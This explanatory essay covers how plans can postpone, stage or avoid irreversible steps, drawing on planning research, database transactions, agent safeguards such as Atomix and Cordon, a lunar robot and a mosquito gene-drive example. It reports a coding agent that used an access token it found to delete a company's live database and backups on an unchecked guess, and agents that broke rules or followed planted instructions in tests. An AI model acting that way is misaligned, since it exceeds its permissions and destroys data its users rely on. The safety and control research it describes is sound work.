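A partial-order plan is a set of steps together with a list of which steps must come before which others. Any sequence that respects the list is a valid way to carry out the plan. Islam, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning*, describe three reasons why one step may have to come before another:

- The first step produces something that the second needs, as breeding the strain does for the release.
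- The first step uses something that the second destroys. An agent has to copy a file to an archive before it deletes the original.
- The first step would destroy something that the second creates for later use. An agent has to empty a folder before it saves a new report there, or the report will be gone when someone wants to send it.

Deordering and reordering both keep a plan's steps and must produce a valid plan. Deordering can only remove constraints on the order of the steps, while reordering can also add constraints, including the reverse of an old one.

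The difference between deordering and reordering can matter for irreversible steps. Suppose a van holds one box at a time, and a plan sends it to a shredder with a box of documents and then to a school with a box of books. The van must be empty before anyone loads the books, and unloading the documents empties it, so simple deordering, which considers individual steps, keeps the shredder trip first. But the van could go to the school first, which would leave more time to discover that someone still needs the documents. Reordering can find this alternative. So can block deordering, which treats each trip as a single unit and checks whether the units can change places.

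Islam and colleagues compared seven methods on 3,345 plans from 46 standard test domains. Simple deordering took about a second per plan and left 24.7% of the pairs of steps unordered on average. Block deordering raised this to 33.9% but took 44 seconds. Two methods that search for the fewest possible ordering constraints did hardly better than simple deordering, partly because they produced no answer for 19% and 52% of the plans, respectively. For those plans, the researchers used the result from simple deordering instead.

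The test domains are artificial, so the percentages may not hold for plans that language models write. A free pair helps only if one of its steps is irreversible. All these methods need a complete description of what each step requires and changes. A plan in ordinary prose doesn't contain this, so the ministry would have to work out the dependencies itself.

### The latest position for each step

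The supplier will not start breeding until the ministry has signed the contract, so step 2 comes before step 3. The strain must exist before anyone can publish or release it, so step 3 comes before steps 4 and 6. The ministry needs the trap counts to plan the release, so step 1 also comes before step 6. Measurement (step 7) follows the release, and the report (step 8) follows the measurement. Draining the wetland (step 5) can come anywhere in the sequence. Including indirect dependencies, 15 of the 28 pairs of steps have a necessary order. That leaves 104 valid sequences, including the AI system's list.

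If d of a plan's n steps depend on a particular step, directly or indirectly, the latest position that step can take is n − d. The d dependent steps have to come after it, and all the other steps can come before it because none of them depends on it.

| Irreversible step | Steps that depend on it | Position in the list | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the contract | Breed, publish, release, measure, report | 2nd | 3rd |
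| Publish the design | None | 4th | 8th |
| Drain the wetland | None | 5th | 8th |
| Release the strain | Measure, report | 6th | 6th |

The ministry can't put every step in its latest possible position. For example, publication and draining can't both be last. The release can stay sixth only if the five steps that don't depend on it, including publication and draining, come first. The ministry can sign the contract third only if it has already trapped the mosquitoes and drained the wetland, so delaying the contract until then would mean draining the wetland earlier.

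The ministry can postpone its first irreversible step by starting with every step that is reversible and doesn't depend on an irreversible one. Trapping is the only such step in this plan, so one of the four irreversible steps must come second. Signing the contract is the natural choice because most of the plan depends on it. The ministry could then proceed in this order: trap, sign, breed, release, measure, publish, drain, report. It would have two years of disease figures before deciding whether to publish the design and whether to drain the wetland, and might find that it didn't need to drain anything.

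This moves the release from sixth place to fourth, though not necessarily to an earlier date. Putting the release later in the order helps only if the ministry learns something before it, so publishing a design or draining a wetland just to fill the time would be pointless. Draining the wetland first might be worthwhile if it could end the disease by itself, because the release would then be unnecessary. When either of two irreversible steps could achieve the goal, the ministry has a reason to start with the one it would regret less.

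### Should publication come before the release?

Outside scrutiny helped to get the PHP flaws repaired, but if the strain's design is published only after the release, the ministry can no longer correct any fault that outside biologists find.

The dependencies don't show this problem because they cover only what makes a step possible. The ministry can release an unpublished strain, just as it can drain a wetland without knowing how many mosquitoes breed there. It therefore has to add ordering constraints that make it wait for information, and whether each is worth adding depends on the value of what it would learn. Requiring trap counts before draining restricts the plan little, since draining can still come last. It is more restrictive to require publication before the release, because three steps then depend on publication. The latest it can come moves from eighth to fifth, so the ministry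 has to publish before it has measured any effect on disease.

Publishing first is also risky, because someone else might build and release the strain. The ministry can reduce the conflict through staged disclosure, with a confidential review before the release and full publication after the measurements.

### Preparing a step without letting it take effect

Computing systems often split an irreversible step in a similar way, into staging and a commit. In staging, the system prepares the whole step without affecting the outside world. For example, an agent might write an email, address it and attach the files, but not send it. The commit is when the staged step takes effect.

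The database engineer Jim Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, set out how this works for transactions, which are groups of actions that must either all take effect or all fail. A bank transfer, for example, must not take money from one account without adding it to the other. Gray sorted actions into three kinds:

- *Unprotected* actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing.
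- *Protected* actions, such as changing a database record, are ones that the system can undo, and must undo if the transaction fails.
- *Real* actions, such as dispensing cash or moving part of an aeroplane's wing, cannot be undone.

For protected actions, the system logs the old values so that it can restore them. Gray compared the log to the string that Theseus unwound in the Labyrinth. Theseus undid his journey in by following the string back, but the Minotaur he had killed stayed dead. Gray later told Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, that drilling a hole in metal and firing a missile are also real actions.

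Gray's rule was that a real action must wait until the transaction commits. Until then, the system only writes the action on a list. If the transaction commits, the system carries out the listed actions, and if it fails, the system discards the list. Each action has a number so that a machine that crashes halfway through the list doesn't dispense the same cash twice when it restarts.

A related rule applies to long computations that save their progress and restart from the last saved point after a crash. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* that a printer cannot take back a printed character, nor can a cash machine take back money it has paid out. If the system returned to a point before the payment, its records would no longer match what had happened. Before releasing an output, the system must therefore make sure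 it can recover the state that produced it. Solving this problem, known as the output commit problem, delays outputs and may slow the system.

The rule protects against crashes but not against bad decisions. A cash machine could save its records perfectly and still pay the wrong person. To protect against an agent's mistakes, the system also has to hold the output until a person or a program has checked the decision.

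Gray also saw that his scheme suited short transactions better than long ones. In his example, a travel agency books flights, a car and hotel rooms with several companies. Each company regards its booking as final, so if the customer cancels the trip, the agency has to cancel the bookings one by one. Gray suggested that, as each booking was made, the computer should record how to compensate for it. If that failed, the computer could send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

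Long transactions cause another problem, because a database usually locks the records that a transaction is changing. Locks that last a second or two bother nobody, but a travel agency can take weeks to arrange a trip, and other people can't wait that long to use the records. Gray proposed that a transaction hold locks only while it is making changes, which lets others see unfinished work that the agency may later cancel. An AI agent's task is often more like arranging a trip than making a bank transfer.

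### Atomix: holding back only what can't be undone

Two systems from 2026 apply these ideas to AI agents. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix lets the agent make the bookings immediately because it can cancel them, perhaps for a fee. It holds the email and tells the agent that it is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings, starting with the latest, and discards the email.

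Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix, which holds messages before sending them, in 500 trials where a problem, such as a failed tool or outdated information, meant that an email should not go out. Atomix sent none of these emails, and it sent all the emails in 500 trials without problems. A system that sent emails immediately and tried to compensate afterwards sent 400 of the 500 unwanted ones. Two older methods of holding messages did as well as Atomix, but programmers had to write more code for each tool. Atomix depends on correct labels, and it sent 300 of the 500 unwanted emails when the researchers mislabelled them.

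If a task has two irreversible effects, one may succeed and the other fail. Databases avoid this with a procedure that Gray compared to a wedding. A coordinator first asks every participant whether it is ready, and a participant that answers yes can no longer withdraw. The coordinator announces the commit only if they all answer yes. Ordinary email servers and most web services can't guarantee in advance that they will complete an action. Atomix therefore has to release irreversible effects one after another, and if a later one keeps failing, it can only stop and report what has already happened.

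Staging also can't delay an effect past the first step that needs it. If an agent needs to know whether a hotel has a room before it can choose a flight, holding its email to the hotel would stop the task. For the same reason, the ministry can't postpone the release until after the measurements.

### Cordon: one check of the whole task

Cordon, the other system, holds back more. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built it to treat everything an agent does for a task as one transaction. It works as follows:

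1. The agent changes files in a shadow copy. It can see and build on its own changes, but the real files stay as they were.
2. Messages and other outward actions go into an outbox instead of leaving.
3. Cordon records which results the agent derived from which earlier ones.
4. When the agent has prepared its changes and messages, Cordon checks them together, along with their origins and the agent's permissions. It can also ask a person to approve a particular action.
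5. If the task passes, Cordon copies the changes to the real files and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards both.

Checking the whole task can find problems that checking each step separately would miss. In one example, an agent investigating a service failure reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Reading logs and sending updates are both normal, but together they could leak the key. Cordon's records connect the message to the logs even if the summary changes the wording.

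Staging also shows what a command would do before it takes effect. In another example, an agent runs a clean-up command in a folder where it has permission to work. The shadow copy shows that the command would delete a large number of files, and Cordon discards the deletions because they exceed a limit. Many users see only the command when they review it, so they would have to predict the deletions.

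Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. Without protection, the agent broke the rules in all 45. Versions of existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and noticed the other five too late. Cordon stopped all 45 before anything took effect. But the researchers built the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so it would probably stop a smaller share of unfamiliar risks.

Postponing effects doesn't seem to make agents worse at ordinary work. On a sample of τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers, the agent succeeded on 90.0% of tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On a sample of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents' use of computer commands, the agent completed every task with or without Cordon.

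When the agent had to wait for approvals and received them, the risky tasks took an average of 31.35 seconds with Cordon and 25.55 seconds without it, an increase of 22.7%. Reviewers received about one approval request per task, which should tire them less than a request for every step. Excluding the waiting time, tasks were about a quarter shorter with Cordon, mainly because it ended long, unsafe runs early. Harmless tasks would not be shortened this way, and Cordon's checks and records took up more than a fifth of the running time, so it would probably slow ordinary work somewhat.

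In 15 trials of failed tasks, Cordon discarded the staged changes in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the agent could continue correctly every time. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences in the files, and the agent could never continue correctly. A more thorough clean-up with Git worked in 12 of the 15 trials but did not restore changed file permissions.

Cordon protects only actions that pass through it. If an unsupported plug-in contacts an outside service directly, Cordon may be able to block or record the call, but it can't stage the effect. It also can't recall a message after the commit, so the check has to catch any mistake while the message is still in the outbox.

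### Different standards for reversible and irreversible actions

A robot can't postpone every action that changes its surroundings until the end of a task, because it often has to move something to find out what to do next. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) developed a method called asymmetric knowledge-level replanning, which relaxes the checks on reversible actions but keeps them strict for irreversible ones. A language model writes the plan, and separate software approves or blocks each step.

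In the paper's main example, a rover looks after an unstaffed base near the Moon's south pole. A module in a power unit has failed, and the spare listed in the inventory is unusable. The only working modules are in units that are switched on, and removing one permanently damages its connector. The rover needs permission from Earth, which takes about five minutes to arrive, and Earth will soon drop below the horizon.

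The software keeps a record, κ, in which every relevant fact is true, false or undecided. It starts from a few trusted facts, such as a surveyed map, and after that only measurements can change it. Neither the inventory nor anything the language model writes can do so. Let pre(a) be the set of conditions that must hold before the robot takes action a. The software then applies this admissibility rule:

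- If a is reversible, the robot may take it unless some condition in pre(a) is false in κ.
- If a is irreversible, the robot may take it only if every condition in pre(a) is true in κ.

The robot may act on an unverified condition only if the action is reversible. The rover may reach for a spare listed in the inventory, since finding the slot empty wastes only a little time, but it may not remove a module from a live unit while the answer from Earth is unknown. When the language model proposes an irreversible action with unverified conditions, the software works out the least demanding set of measurements that would settle them all before any deadline, and the robot makes those measurements first. If a reversible action fails because of an unverified condition, the robot has to check that condition before relying on it again.

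In effect, the method constrains the order of the plan's steps so that the measurements that matter come before the irreversible step. The ministry has to do this by hand when it requires trap counts before draining or a review before the release.

Huang and colleagues proved three theorems about the method. Under the safety theorem, no irreversible action starts while one of its conditions is false, however bad the plan or the inventory. This holds if the trusted facts are true, conclusive measurements are correct and actions change only what their descriptions list. The proof is short because false claims that never enter κ can't cause harm.

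According to the cost theorem, any method that decides only from the time and κ, and that verifies all conditions before an irreversible action, must spend a certain minimum amount of time finding out whether the conditions hold. Asymmetric replanning spends exactly that minimum, except where an ordinary action could have settled a condition in less time than a measurement.

The completion theorem needs stronger assumptions. A valid plan must exist at every point, the planner must always find it, and every action must have some chance of succeeding and of giving a clear result. Under these assumptions, the run ends with probability one in a verified success or a certified hold. In a certified hold, the robot stops and identifies an irreversible action that no method of this kind could take during the rest of the mission. This is more informative than an ordinary halt, which may mean only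 that the programmers did not foresee the situation.

### What the lunar tests found

Huang and colleagues compared asymmetric replanning with two simpler rules. The first verifies the conditions of every action, reversible or not. The second allows any action unless a condition is already known to be false. They ran 21,000 simulated trials of each rule with correct measurements, including some in which every inventory entry was wrong. Asymmetric replanning never took an irreversible action on a false condition, while the second rule did so in about 7% of trials. The first rule was as safe as asymmetric replanning, so its extra checks on reversible actions had no safety benefit.

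Verifying everything took the most time in a more detailed simulation, which used a language model as planner and covered nine missions with unexpected faults or wrong records. The robot ran each mission three times under each rule. Compared with the fastest successful run on the same mission, the median run took 1.50 times as long when the robot verified everything, 1.13 times as long when it acted on assumptions, and 1.10 times as long under asymmetric replanning.

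Caution added more time than these ratios indicate. The median run took 991 seconds under asymmetric replanning and 801 seconds under the rule that acts on assumptions. The largest difference came from a delivery in which the robot had picked up an item before it needed to read a label. Reading the label took less than six seconds, but the robot could do it only with an empty gripper, and putting the item down and picking it up again took about eight minutes.

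The restraint was needed, because the language model proposed an irreversible action with an undecided condition 19 times in 58 detailed runs. The researchers inserted four more such proposals, and the software withheld all 23. When the rule was to act on assumptions instead, the robot carried out all 21 such proposals in 36 runs, and eight of them were harmful. Six times it delivered cargo to a full stand, and the cargo ended up on the ground, where the robot couldn't pick it up.

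Postponing an irreversible action can also mean starting a check earlier. In one set of runs, Earth set after 925 seconds and a request for permission took 308.5 seconds, so the rover had to send it within the first 616.5 seconds. In two runs it did so, received permission and finished the repair. In the third, the language model proposed the request only after 723.5 seconds, and the software stopped the mission almost immediately. The ministry would likewise need to start a confidential review early if the review takes six months and the supplier can keep the strain ready for only three.

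The safety theorem assumes that measurements are correct. The researchers also ran trials with wrong readings, and found no harmful irreversible actions in 5,000 trials with error rates of up to 2%. At 5% there were two in 1,000 trials, and at 10% there were four. The simulated rover's overall error rate was below this range, at 0.72%, but its readings of what it was holding were wrong 4.7% of the time. The researchers also treated errors as independent. Low sunlight on the Moon could make several readings wrong at once, and no one has yet tested the method on a rover there.

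The method also depends on a correct list of irreversible actions. The list used here included only removing a module from a live unit and handing over cargo. Picking up and putting down objects counted as reversible because the robot can undo these actions when they go as intended. But it dropped objects in 10 of 196 such actions and couldn't lift anything from the ground, which caused five of the 58 runs to fail. These failures don't contradict the theorem, which covers only the actions on the list.

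The ministry could apply the same rule to its plan. It could set traps based on rough estimates, since traps are easy to move, but release the strain only after verifying the necessary conditions. Tests could verify that the supplier has bred the right strain, but no measurement before the release can establish that the strain will be harmless in the wild. If the rule required proof of harmlessness, the ministry could never release the strain, so it would have to accept an imperfect test to release it at all.

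## When can an irreversible step be replaced or made reversible?

Even if the health ministry reordered the steps in its plan, four of them would still be irreversible. The ministry may be able to avoid some of these four, though each way of doing so has a drawback. It could prepare a way to undo a step, delay the moment at which the step becomes final, or reach the same goal by other means.

### Saving the means of undoing a step

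Because a step may destroy the information that its reversal requires, the preparation usually has to come first. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, describe a system that builds the preparation into agents' tools. Every tool that makes a reversible change has three parts:

- *Prepare* runs just before the change and saves whatever the reversal will need. For a deletion, it copies the database's structure and contents.
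- *Execute* makes the change.
- *Reverse* is a separate script that uses the saved material to restore the earlier situation.

CoAgent is meant for several agents working on the same live system at once. It lets their changes take effect immediately instead of holding them in an outbox, because an agent repairing a running group of servers has to see whether the repair helped. It fixes the agents' order at the start, and if their changes arrive out of order, it can reverse some of them and reapply them in the right order.

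Emails to outsiders and payments are exceptions, because no script can reverse them. An agent may send such an email or make a payment only after every agent ahead of it in the order has committed its work. This rule only postpones the irreversible step. The delay keeps an agent from acting on information that another agent is about to change, but it doesn't ensure that the payment is a good idea.

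In one test, agents worked through 71 tasks diagnosing or repairing faults on a small group of servers. A second AI system, which could read the servers' settings but not change them, wrote tools when the agents needed them. Of the 25 tools it wrote, 12 changed something, and it found a working reversal for each of these. The agents completed 63 tasks with the tools, compared with 45 for an agent that used ordinary commands. Lyu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the tools, which suggested what to check, so the improvement is not evidence that the reversals helped.

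CoAgent deletes the saved material when the agent's session commits, so it can't undo a mistake that someone notices later. Keeping the material longer would take more storage, and restoring an old copy might erase other people's later work. *POLAR* (2026) describes two related systems. SagaLLM writes compensating actions when it builds a workflow, while STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions that an "undo agent" can reverse.

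Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, an agent may treat a step as restorable only after confirming that the saved copy exists. Restoring a file doesn't undo a payment, a change in access rights or an automatic process that the edit set off. Waghmare and Sufi examined 59 recorded cases in which an agent added text to a file, and only 15 met the conditions for relying on a private copy. In a simulation, all 15 files could be restored exactly. But 14 of the 15 cases came from runs in which testers had planted malicious instructions, and the agent would no longer have needed approval for those edits. Making a step reversible can therefore remove a review, which is risky if nobody checks the result afterwards.

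### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, gave a routine task to a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), the agent was working in a test environment when it found that a credential didn't match, and it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. The token gave it full control over PocketOS's data at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

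The agent deleted the live database and the backups stored on the same volume with one command. Crane said it took nine seconds. According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, when he asked the agent about it, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. A language model's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong, but this one fits the events.

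Railway recovered the data, although it had initially indicated to Crane that it could not, and Techzine had reported that several months of data could not be fully recovered. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that PocketOS got everything back. Railway keeps separate backups at another location in case of a fire or hardware failure, but the agent's command had made the backups look unavailable.

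The deletion was thus irreversible for Crane, who had no access to the other copies, but not for Railway. Even a full recovery couldn't undo the hours rental companies had gone without recent bookings, or the work people had to do to reconstruct records by hand.

Railway already had a recovery window, but the agent's command bypassed it. Anyone who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to cancel, but a deletion request sent directly to Railway's API took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes and delayed the deletion of backups too. Railway (2026) explained in its release notes of 1 May that the change was meant to keep a faulty script or an overeager agent from wiping out data with a single request. A recovery window needs to cover every route to a step, because an agent may try any command that seems to work.

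The recovery window also has to be long enough for someone to notice the deletion. Replit (2025) keeps deleted databases for seven days. Suppose people take m days on average to notice a deletion, and are equally likely to notice it on any day if they haven't already. Their chance of noticing within w days is then 1 − e^(−w/m). If m is 1, as it might be for a busy website, they notice 86% of deletions within two days and 99.9% within seven. If m is 10, as it might be for an archive, the figures are 18% and 50%. Weekends matter too, since a 48-hour window that opens on a Friday evening closes before most offices reopen.

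Moving data to the trash delays its deletion, which is a drawback when the deletion was right, for instance when a customer has asked a company to erase personal data. It also gives no protection if the agent can empty the trash.

### Organisms that die out

Releasing living things can be reversible if they don't establish themselves. The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living cattle and other warm-blooded animals. To eliminate it, governments bred flies, sterilised them with radiation and released them. A wild female mates only once, so if she mates with a sterile male she has no offspring. KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight* reports that the United States released 500 million sterile flies a week in the 1960s and 1970s. The sterile flies live for about 21 days and can't reproduce, so few remain a month after releases stop.

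The benefit can also be lost. The United States closed its fly factories after eliminating the screwworm, which eventually left a single plant in Panama, according to The Independent's *The US has a new center in Texas*. In 2023 the screwworm broke through the barrier that the releases had maintained between Colombia and Panama, and in June 2026 it reached the United States. Officials counted only 48 US cases by the end of August, but the Panama plant could produce just 100 million flies a week, and a new factory in Texas will not open until late 2027. Dave Taylor, an entomologist who worked on the original programme, blamed the closures on overconfidence.

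A self-limiting strain is a genetic version of the same idea. *Towards the genetic control of invasive species* explains that the population returns to its unmodified state if people stop releasing the strain. These strains are mainly useful for shrinking a population, for example by killing the young before they can reproduce. A gene that blocks a disease generally needs a gene drive to stay common enough in the population to matter.

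The earlier formula for the spread of a gene drive, (1 + e)(1 − s), shows how quickly an ordinary modified gene would disappear. Without a drive, e is 0, so the number of carriers is multiplied by 1 − s each generation. If the modification reduces offspring by 30% and the ministry releases 10,000 carriers, an average of fewer than one carrier is left after 26 generations, or about two years at twelve generations a year. With a 5% reduction, this takes 180 generations, or fifteen years.

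To maintain N carriers, the ministry has to release sN new ones every generation. Keeping 100,000 carriers on the island would take 360,000 mosquitoes a year if s is 0.3, but only 60,000 if s is 0.05. The ministry must therefore choose between a strain that disappears quickly and one that takes fewer mosquitoes to maintain.

Some biologists want a drive that spreads for a while and then stops, which would need fewer releases. *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations* proposes a chain of genetic elements in which each element makes the next one spread. Nothing drives the first element, so natural selection gradually removes it. The second then stops spreading and disappears, and so on down the chain. Dhole, Vella and colleagues (2018), in *Invasion and migration of spatially self‐limiting gene drives*, compared three designs in a mathematical model and found that the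 daisy chain needed the smallest release. But if a drive needs only a few carriers to take hold on the target island, it may also take hold on a neighboring island that a few carriers reach.

Another version scatters many such elements through an animal's genome. An animal passes on half of them when it mates with a wild one, so a line that starts with 16 has one left on average after four such matings. The drive stops when none remain. *Novel combination of CRISPR-based gene drives eliminates resistance and localises spread* modelled this for a population of 3,000 squirrels and found that people could halt the decline by no longer releasing modified animals.

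These designs have had little testing in living animals. *Harnessing Wolbachia cytoplasmic incompatibility alleles for confined gene drive* mentions laboratory demonstrations of some self-limiting drives in flies, but in 2020 *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines for the molecular characterisation* still described daisy chains as theoretical. If a chance rearrangement of the genome let a later element drive an earlier one, a daisy chain would become a loop and might spread indefinitely.

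### Telling a few reviewers first

The ministry could show the strain's design to a few biologists in confidence before deciding whether to publish it. If the biologists found a serious fault or a way to misuse the design, the ministry could still cancel publication. Disclosing the design to the reviewers would itself be irreversible, but it would reach fewer people than publication would.

The PHP team kept the flaws in PHP mostly private for about ten weeks. Mynavi News explains that this gave the team time to prepare a fix and send it in advance to the companies that distribute PHP. The secrecy failed in the last two days. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, Amazon then detected several versions of the attack, probably from more than one attacker, in the twelve hours before the official release.

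The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know the design. If each person has a 2% chance of leaking it, and they act independently, the design stays secret 90% of the time with five people and 36% of the time with fifty. The ministry should start with a handful of reviewers and add others only when it needs them. It should also write the embargo and its end date on the document itself, so that anyone who receives a copy sees the conditions. The drawback is that the ministry loses the scrutiny of people it didn't think to invite.

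### Contracts and laws with an exit

A break clause lets a party end a contract on set dates. Under the invented terms of the ministry's twenty-year contract, leaving after three years would cost 85 million in fees. Suppose a break clause reduced this to 10 million, and there is a one-in-five chance that the ministry will want to leave then. The clause would save the ministry 15 million on average, so it should accept a price up to 15 million higher to have the clause included. But if it left, it would still be without the mosquito-control teams it had closed in the meantime.

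The party that wants to leave also has to follow the clause exactly. The company Mannai had London leases that it could end on 13 January 1995, but its notices gave the date as 12 January. The landlord rejected them. The case went to Britain's highest court, which decided in Mannai's favour in 1997 by three votes to two.

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. The law's supporters then need a majority to keep it, whereas normally its opponents would need one to repeal it. The United States banned certain semi-automatic weapons in 1994 for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. But a sunset clause guarantees only that the question comes up again. Sixteen of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire after four years, and Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006.

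In escrow, a third party holds money or property until someone meets a condition. When Iran agreed to free 52 American hostages in January 1981, the United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets to an account at the Bank of England, under the control of Algeria's central bank. The money could be used for the agreed payments only after Algeria confirmed that the hostages had left Iran. Neither government had to take an irreversible step and trust the other to follow. Escrow needs a third party that both sides trust and a condition that someone can check. The ministry could hold the supplier's fee in escrow until tests confirm that the supplier has bred the right strain, but escrow would not work for a promise that the strain will prove harmless.

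### Plans that can be aborted

*Abortable plans* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of an AI system that has to paint a car pink and builds self-copying microscopic machines to do it. A shutdown button would stop the AI system, but the machines might carry on. A plan is abortable if people can readily call it off at any point with very little net effect on the world, counting both the steps already taken and the abort itself. To make this plan abortable, the AI system would design the machines in advance so that all of them, including the copies, quietly self-destruct on an abort command.

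An abort command for machines already released has to reach practically all of them, since a few survivors could multiply again. Repeating the command won't help with machines that can't receive it.

The self-destruct command must also still work on the copies. If there are a billion machines and the self-destruct mechanism is broken in one in a million, a thousand will survive however often the command is sent. Only those will be left to multiply, and their copies will inherit the fault. Someone also has to give the command before the machines do serious harm, since destroying them doesn't heal anyone they have injured. And the command has to be secure, or an outsider could use it to destroy machines that people rely on.

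Copies are safer if they die unless people keep them alive, because then no message has to reach them. Oxitec engineered mosquitoes whose young usually die without an antibiotic that breeders supply in the laboratory. It released males of this strain in the Brazilian city of Jacobina from 2013 to 2015, and most of their offspring died. A few survived, however, and geneticists reported in 2019 that other genes from the laboratory strain had entered the local population. Oxitec disputed how they presented this finding, and nobody has shown that the genes did any harm.

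An AI system that plans for an abort also needs a definition of "very little net effect", and nobody has a satisfactory one. *Low impact* describes an AI system that has to cure cancer while changing the world as little as possible, and that might kill other people to keep the death rate constant. Counting every physical change doesn't work either, because any action eventually alters the weather and so all plans look equally disruptive. The essay suggests that an imperfect measure could still help list a plan's largest effects, so that people can ask about them. Many tasks have a simpler solution. If a plan to paint something pink uses a material that copies itself, a reviewer can ask why it doesn't use ordinary paint.

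### The island plan with substitutes

The ministry could replace all four of its irreversible steps:

| Original step | Substitute | What the ministry gives up | What it still can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a twenty-year contract | A contract with a break every three years, and the breeding instructions in escrow in case the supplier fails | A lower price, and the savings from closing its own control teams | Money already spent |
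| Publish the design | A confidential review before the release, with publication decided later | Outside scrutiny in the meantime | What the reviewers have learned |
| Drain the wetland | Treating the water with bacteria that kill mosquito larvae | A one-time solution, since the treatment wears off within weeks | The deaths of larvae and perhaps of other insects |
| Release the self-spreading strain | Repeated releases of a self-limiting strain | Lasting protection from one small release | Any harm during the releases, and perhaps a few stray genes |

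Before changing anything, it could also survey the wetland and start a colony of the island's unmodified mosquitoes. These precautions are fairly cheap and would give it something to restore from.

The new release step might achieve less than the old one, because a self-limiting strain would probably reduce the number of mosquitoes without eliminating them, and more could arrive from elsewhere. But the ministry could measure the effect each season and stop by ordering no more mosquitoes. *Harnessing Wolbachia cytoplasmic incompatibility alleles for confined gene drive* mentions that a self-limiting drive could modify a population temporarily as a test. The ministry could run such a test before deciding on a permanent strain, although a drive that dies out after a few years can't show the effects a permanent one would have after twenty years.

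Stopping the releases would leave the islanders more vulnerable to malaria than they were before the releases began, because people who are no longer exposed to the disease gradually lose their partial immunity. São Tomé greatly reduced malaria in the early 1980s by spraying houses with the insecticide DDT, and a severe epidemic followed in 1985 and 1986, after the spraying had stopped. If the ministry's money ran out after eight years, the mosquitoes could recover when the islanders had less immunity. The ministry would therefore need a reserve of bed nets and medicines for the years after the last release, and it should include their cost when it compares the two plans.

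## Do AI systems avoid irreversible steps?

The AI system's island plan put all four irreversible steps before the first measurement of disease, so the health ministry had to find the safer version itself. To avoid this unprompted, an AI system would need to recognise that a step is irreversible, hold back from it until it is justified, and propose a plan that postpones the step or makes it unnecessary. Researchers first tried to build in this caution by adding a penalty for losing options to an agent's goal. Tests of current agents mostly measure whether they hold back from irreversible steps.

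### A penalty for lost options

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. If it earns reward only for crossing a room quickly, it has no reason to walk around a vase. Programmers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they can't list everything an agent might break. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes a general penalty for making states of the world harder to reach.

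Let R(x; s) measure how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, it is 1 if any route exists and 0 if none does. Let b be a baseline state for comparison, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. If S is the set of all states and |S| is their number, the penalty for being in state x is:

d(x; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0), summed over every s in S

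The penalty d is the average loss of reachability over all states. States that become easier to reach don't offset the loss. The agent maximises its reward minus β × d, where β sets the weight of the penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the relative reachability penalty in small grid worlds. In one, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the right. The agent can't exactly undo either push, because moving the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, is therefore the same for both pushes, and the agent took the shortest route. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer route, because pushing the box into the corner rules out every arrangement in which the box is somewhere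 else and so brings a larger penalty.

In an invented example with 100 possible arrangements, the push into the corner rules out 80 and the push to the right rules out 10, so the penalties are 0.8 and 0.1. If the agent loses two extra points by taking the longer route and the penalty is applied once, it chooses that route when β × 0.7 is greater than 2, so β must exceed about 2.9. But β must also be low enough for the agent to take irreversible steps that the task requires. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of breaking eggs to make an omelette.

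### Freezing the world and undoing the benefit

The results depend heavily on the baseline, the state against which changes are measured. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized even for changes it didn't cause. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carried a dish to a hungry customer. The agent only had to walk to a goal, but it took the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty for the dish being eaten, which can't be undone. A much more capable system with this incentive might try to keep the world as it was, for example by controlling the weather or stopping people from changing anything.

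An agent has a reason to undo its own good work if the baseline is what would have happened had it never acted. In another test, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase that was about to fall off a conveyor belt. It took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. A cancer-curing system that killed people to keep the death rate constant would be doing the same thing on a larger scale.

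Krakovna and colleagues avoided both failures by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. This stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects unless the agent also predicts what will happen later. It also gives the agent no reason to remedy harm it has already set in motion. Doing nothing is sometimes a poor standard. A self-driving car that does nothing on a winding road will crash, so this baseline would treat any smaller accident as harmless.

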